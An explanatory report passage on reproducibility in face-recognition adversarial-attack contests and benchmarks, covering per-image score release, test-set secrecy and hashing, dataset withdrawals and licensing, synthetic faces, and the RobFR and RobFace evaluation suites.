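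MLSec 2022 ran its model as an online service. Adversa AI describes the ten photographs as ordinary PNG files, so anyone who has them can still make new attack images. Scoring those images requires the model, which only the operators can provide once such a service closes. Publishing the score of every submitted image would at least have preserved the original result and shown why the organisers' totals for Bunzel and Graner differ from those in the entrants' own paper.

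Services that stay online can change without notice. *Face-Off* (2020) retested three commercial face recognition services and found that altered images still transferred to all of them, to varying degrees, even though the services may have been retrained in between. The researchers inferred that the providers had not added any protection against such images, but the providers may have added one that didn't work. If the attacks had stopped working, the reason would also have been unclear, because a new network can block old attack images by chance. Running the same clean pairs each time would show whether the service had changed.

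The organiser of an attack contest can avoid these problems by releasing the target when the contest ends, because it no longer needs to be secret. *1st Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025) released both its test set and the four classifiers that entrants had attacked.

### Releasing a score for every image

Per-image scores take up little space. In the recognition track of the 2025 challenge, four systems each processed 111,000 clean pairs and 264,000 attacks, if the organisers used the whole private set. The resulting 1.5 million similarity scores would take up about 6 MB at four bytes each. With these scores and the labels, readers could work out the unstated weights behind the overall attack success rates, count the attacks of each type and apply a different threshold. Similarity scores are also safer to publish than embeddings, because someone could match an embedding against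 other photographs of the same person.

The scores have to come from attacks that continued past the threshold. RobFR, the software library by Yang and colleagues, logs each altered image's similarity score, the size of the alteration and whether the attack succeeded. The library's code repository, ShawnXYang's *Face Robustness Benchmark (RobFR)*, shows four log lines from an evasion test on a network called MobileFace, with similarities of 0.2109, 0.2107, 0.2104 and 0.2093. MobileFace's threshold is a squared distance of 1.578, equivalent to a similarity of 0.211, so all four images are just below it.

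The four attacks' scores are so close to the threshold because the test searches for the smallest alteration that works. If a reader rescored the log at a threshold of 0.20, all four attacks would appear to fail, although slightly larger alterations would probably have succeeded. The log therefore supports conclusions about only one threshold, and an organiser who wants to report results at several thresholds has to run the search again for each.

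### A review before the final ranking

Idiap reviewed the materials needed to reproduce each entry before publishing the final ranking of SDFR, its 2024 contest on training recognition systems with synthetic faces. Entrants submitted their trained networks by 11 March, and a provisional ranking appeared on 13 March. The reproduction materials were due on 15 March, and Idiap published the final ranking on 5 April.

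Each team had to supply:

- the source code for generating the faces and training the network
- the face generator, or a link to it
- the software configuration
- the number of images and identities, the hardware used and the approximate training time
- a written description of the method

The networks had to be in ONNX, a format that many programs can run, and each came with the team's scores for a set of sample images. Idiap could presumably compare those scores with the ones it got from running the network, which would catch mistakes in loading the network or preparing the images.

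The rules state that the materials "do not change the ranking", but they disqualify teams that leave any out. Since Idiap ranked entries by a sum of ranks, removing one team could also have changed the order of the others.

The review mattered more than it would in most contests because all seven test sets were public collections of real photographs. Any team could have trained on them, so the code and data were the main evidence that a team had followed the rules. Still, the rules don't require Idiap to retrain any network, and reading code is a weaker check than running it, because a team could submit code that follows the rules with a network it had trained some other way.

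Retraining takes a lot of computing time. For MCS 2018, atmyre and colleagues report training times of 2, 3 and 11 hours for three of their five surrogate networks, using two graphics cards, and warn that the main attack may take more than 30 hours. That adds up to at least 46 hours for one entry. Checking ten such entries one after another would take about 19 days, nearly all of Idiap's three weeks, so an organiser might retrain only the entries in line for a prize.

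Some organisers make reruns easier by restricting how teams submit. Poisoned Chalice's *Submission Rules*, for a contest outside face recognition, require either a container recipe or a list of software with exact version numbers. The organisers run the code on a fixed setup and can disqualify an entry whose results they can't reproduce.

### What the 2025 challenge released

The 2025 Adversarial Attack Challenge opened on 17 March with a dataset and instructions on GitHub, according to Biometric Update. Tremoço and colleagues say they received ten requests for the data and that the challenge releases its dataset and attack package to researchers. Financial IT's *IJCB 2025 Competition Concludes With Breakthrough Insights on Face Recognition Security* (1 September 2025) describes the release as "a full benchmark, dataset, and open-source adversarial toolkit".

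None of these accounts gives an address for the files. IAPR lists a challenge page on the website of Youverse, one of the organisers, so a reader would have to start there or write to the organisers. The published record doesn't show whether the files are still available. A permanent archive with its own identifier, cited in the paper, would have let readers find the files and check their availability.

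| Material | What the published accounts say |
|---|---|
| Training images, clean and altered | Released |
| Attack package | Released |
| Private test photographs and attacks | No mention of a release, unless "full benchmark" includes them |
| Settings of the private attacks | Withheld during the contest and absent from the paper |
| Entrants' code and networks | Prizes were for open-source solutions, but the paper links to none |
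| Scores for each image | No mention |

If the files are available, an outsider could train a new defence on the same images the entrants used, but would need the other items to rerun the published entries or recompute their ranking.

Another tester could only partly reproduce the main finding. They could draw black grids on other photographs, but the width and spacing of the lines determine how much of the face is hidden. Without those settings, a tester who got a much lower error rate could not tell whether the systems were better or the lines were thinner.

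### When the photographs can't be shared

Face datasets can also become unavailable. In the first version of the RobFR paper, *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* (2020), Yang and colleagues say they trained their own networks, 11 of the 15 they tested, on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs. Microsoft had withdrawn that collection in 2019. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace, one of RobFR's four sources of test images, in 2020.

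Idiap explains that such collections are controversial because researchers gathered the photographs by crawling the internet, which raises legal, ethical and privacy concerns. Copies of a withdrawn collection often remain in circulation, but using one raises the same objection that led to its withdrawal. Withdrawals cause problems in other areas of biometrics too. According to IAPR's competition page, the withdrawal of NIST SD27, a widely used fingerprint database, made it harder to develop and evaluate methods for recognising fingerprints left at crime scenes.

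A dataset's licence can restrict a contest even while the dataset is available. CelebA's terms allow only non-commercial research and forbid users from redistributing the images. An organiser therefore needs permission to release altered CelebA images, but could instead publish only the changes to each pixel and let readers apply them to their own copies.

Recording volunteers avoids much of this. The face-attack dataset of Ma and colleagues has 18,250 real videos of 2,875 participants, and anyone who makes such recordings can ask each person to agree to have their face altered and published. If some participants later change their minds and their videos are removed, the organiser should number the versions of the dataset and rescore a few reference systems on each, so that readers can see how much the removals changed the results.

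### Publishing a test set and keeping it hidden

Keeping the test images hidden protects a contest against gaming, but outsiders need those images to rerun the entries. Organisers can release them after the contest, though the next contest will then need new ones. SAFAIR's organisers planned such a release, and the timeline in TUM's *SPARTA SAFAIR AI Contest* (2021) lists the evaluation images for release with the results on 21 June 2021.

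If an organiser publishes a hash of the test files before entries open, they can later prove that nobody changed the files during the contest. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel gives a different code. Anyone who later receives the images can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

Organizers could also split the people in the test set at random, publish one half and keep the other for later entries. A system that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. If the 11,000 same-person pairs of the 2025 challenge were split evenly, a system that accepts 70% of altered pairs would have a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points on each half. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap between the halves of more than about 1.7 points, though this threshold would be somewhat higher if pairs share a person.

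If privacy prevents any release, the organiser can keep running new entries on the hidden images, but somebody has to maintain that service for years. According to IAPR, after each LivDet-Iris contest on detecting fake irises closes, researchers can follow its protocol on public datasets and compare their methods with the winners.

### Synthetic faces

Computer-generated faces still depend on real photographs, so they may not fully solve the consent problem even though the people they show don't exist. Idiap's entrants, for example, could train a face generator on real faces without identity labels and guide it with an existing recogniser such as ArcFace.

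Idiap notes that researchers are still working out how to generate enough variety in synthetic faces, both between people and between pictures of the same person. The SDFR results show that synthetic faces were still far from replacing real ones for training in 2024. At a false accept rate of one in 10,000, the winner rejected 32% of genuine pairs on IJB-C.

Another problem with a synthetic test set is that two images show the same person only because the generator's designer intended it, not because they are photographs of one real person. If ArcFace helped decide which pictures belong together, the test may favour networks that resemble ArcFace. An organiser can check for this by running a few systems and known attacks on both real and synthetic faces. If the rankings agree, the organiser can release the synthetic set and keep the real one private.

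### RobFR as a standing benchmark

Unlike a one-time contest, a standing benchmark lets developers test new systems for as long as its software and data last. Yang and colleagues designed RobFR for this purpose. It covers 15 ordinary networks, nine networks with defences and two commercial services. Its tests include evasion and impersonation attacks, with and without access to the model, and measure the alteration to the image in two ways. For attacks without access, each of the 15 ordinary networks serves as the surrogate against the other 14, which gives 210 combinations.

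The next table shows some of the repository's results for evasion on LFW. Each distance is the median L2 size of the smallest successful alterations, adjusted for image size, so higher numbers mean more robustness. BIM is one of the gradient attacks from SAFAIR's qualifying round, and C&W searches directly for a small successful change.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean pairs | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
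| None | 99.6% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training, PGD-AT | 91.3% | 2.37 | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training, TRADES | 91.0% | 2.70 | 2.38 |

Compressing the image appears to improve robustness by 62% against BIM, but the gain disappears against C&W. Someone relying on a benchmark with only BIM would have chosen a defence that another standard attack defeats. Random resizing looks strong against both, but Athalye and colleagues had already defeated a similar defence with an adaptive attack in 2018, two years before RobFR appeared. Even when a benchmark computes new images for each system, a defence can score well just because it resists the particular attacks used.

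RobFR also shows why organisers should release trained networks as well as descriptions. The first version of the paper lists softmax as the loss, the formula minimised in training, for six of the networks. The later version lists LMCL for the same six. Their accuracies and thresholds are identical in both versions, so presumably only the description changed. Someone who followed the first version could have trained quite different networks.

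The RobFR repository has 23 commits but no numbered releases, so a paper that reports a RobFR score should state which commit it used. If the paper selects test pairs at random, as Yang and colleagues did with 6,000 pairs from MegaFace, it should also list them.

### RobFace and the limits of a fixed suite

Computing new attacks for every system is slow, and the strongest attacks need access to the system's network. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, propose RobFace, a fixed set of altered images that a tester runs through the system. The alterations include faint noise, glasses, hats, masks, and changes in lighting, rotation and lens distortion.

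To build it, they collected altered images that transfer between networks. They then selected a subset whose results on several surrogate systems closely followed two slower measures of robustness. One was the outcome of fresh gradient-based attacks. The other was the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of images. If L is small, a small alteration can't move the embedding far. Computing L exactly is impractical even for small networks.

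RobFace is more than 200 times faster than the existing methods because each image passes through the system once, with no search. That figure excludes the one-time work of building the suite. Zhang and Sun report strong correlations with both slower measures for every kind of alteration. But the evaluation covered nine systems, which is few for estimating a correlation. With that many, an observed correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.98. A high correlation also means only that the suite ranks systems in a similar order, and doesn't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

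Earlier researchers also used fixed sets such as TALFW, which consists of LFW photographs with alterations already added. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) used TALFW to test four commercial services whose networks the researchers could not inspect. Adding the paper's defence to one of them, Face++, raised all five reported measures of recognition, the lowest from 3.13% to 43.72%. Such a comparison is quick and easy to repeat, provided nobody has trained on the images.

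Zhang and Sun tested the effect of training on the published suite. Training raised one system's score on the glasses images from 0 to 0.98, but the system scored 0.52 on a new version of the suite made with a different random seed. Nearly half of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the published images. The rest carried over to other prepared glasses, but that doesn't show that the system would withstand glasses designed against the retrained network.

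A developer can use a published suite instead of fresh attacks to check whether an update has weakened a system, as long as the suite's images are kept out of training. Contest entrants have a reason to train on those images, so a published suite can't replace fresh attacks in a contest. Zhang and Sun address this by generating the suite from a secret seed, which an organiser would have to change for each contest.

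The suite's speed is still useful for choosing finalists. Suppose fresh attacks take 200 hours per system and the suite takes one hour. Testing 100 entries with fresh attacks would take 20,000 hours. Screening them all with a secret suite and running fresh attacks on only the best five would take 1,100 hours.
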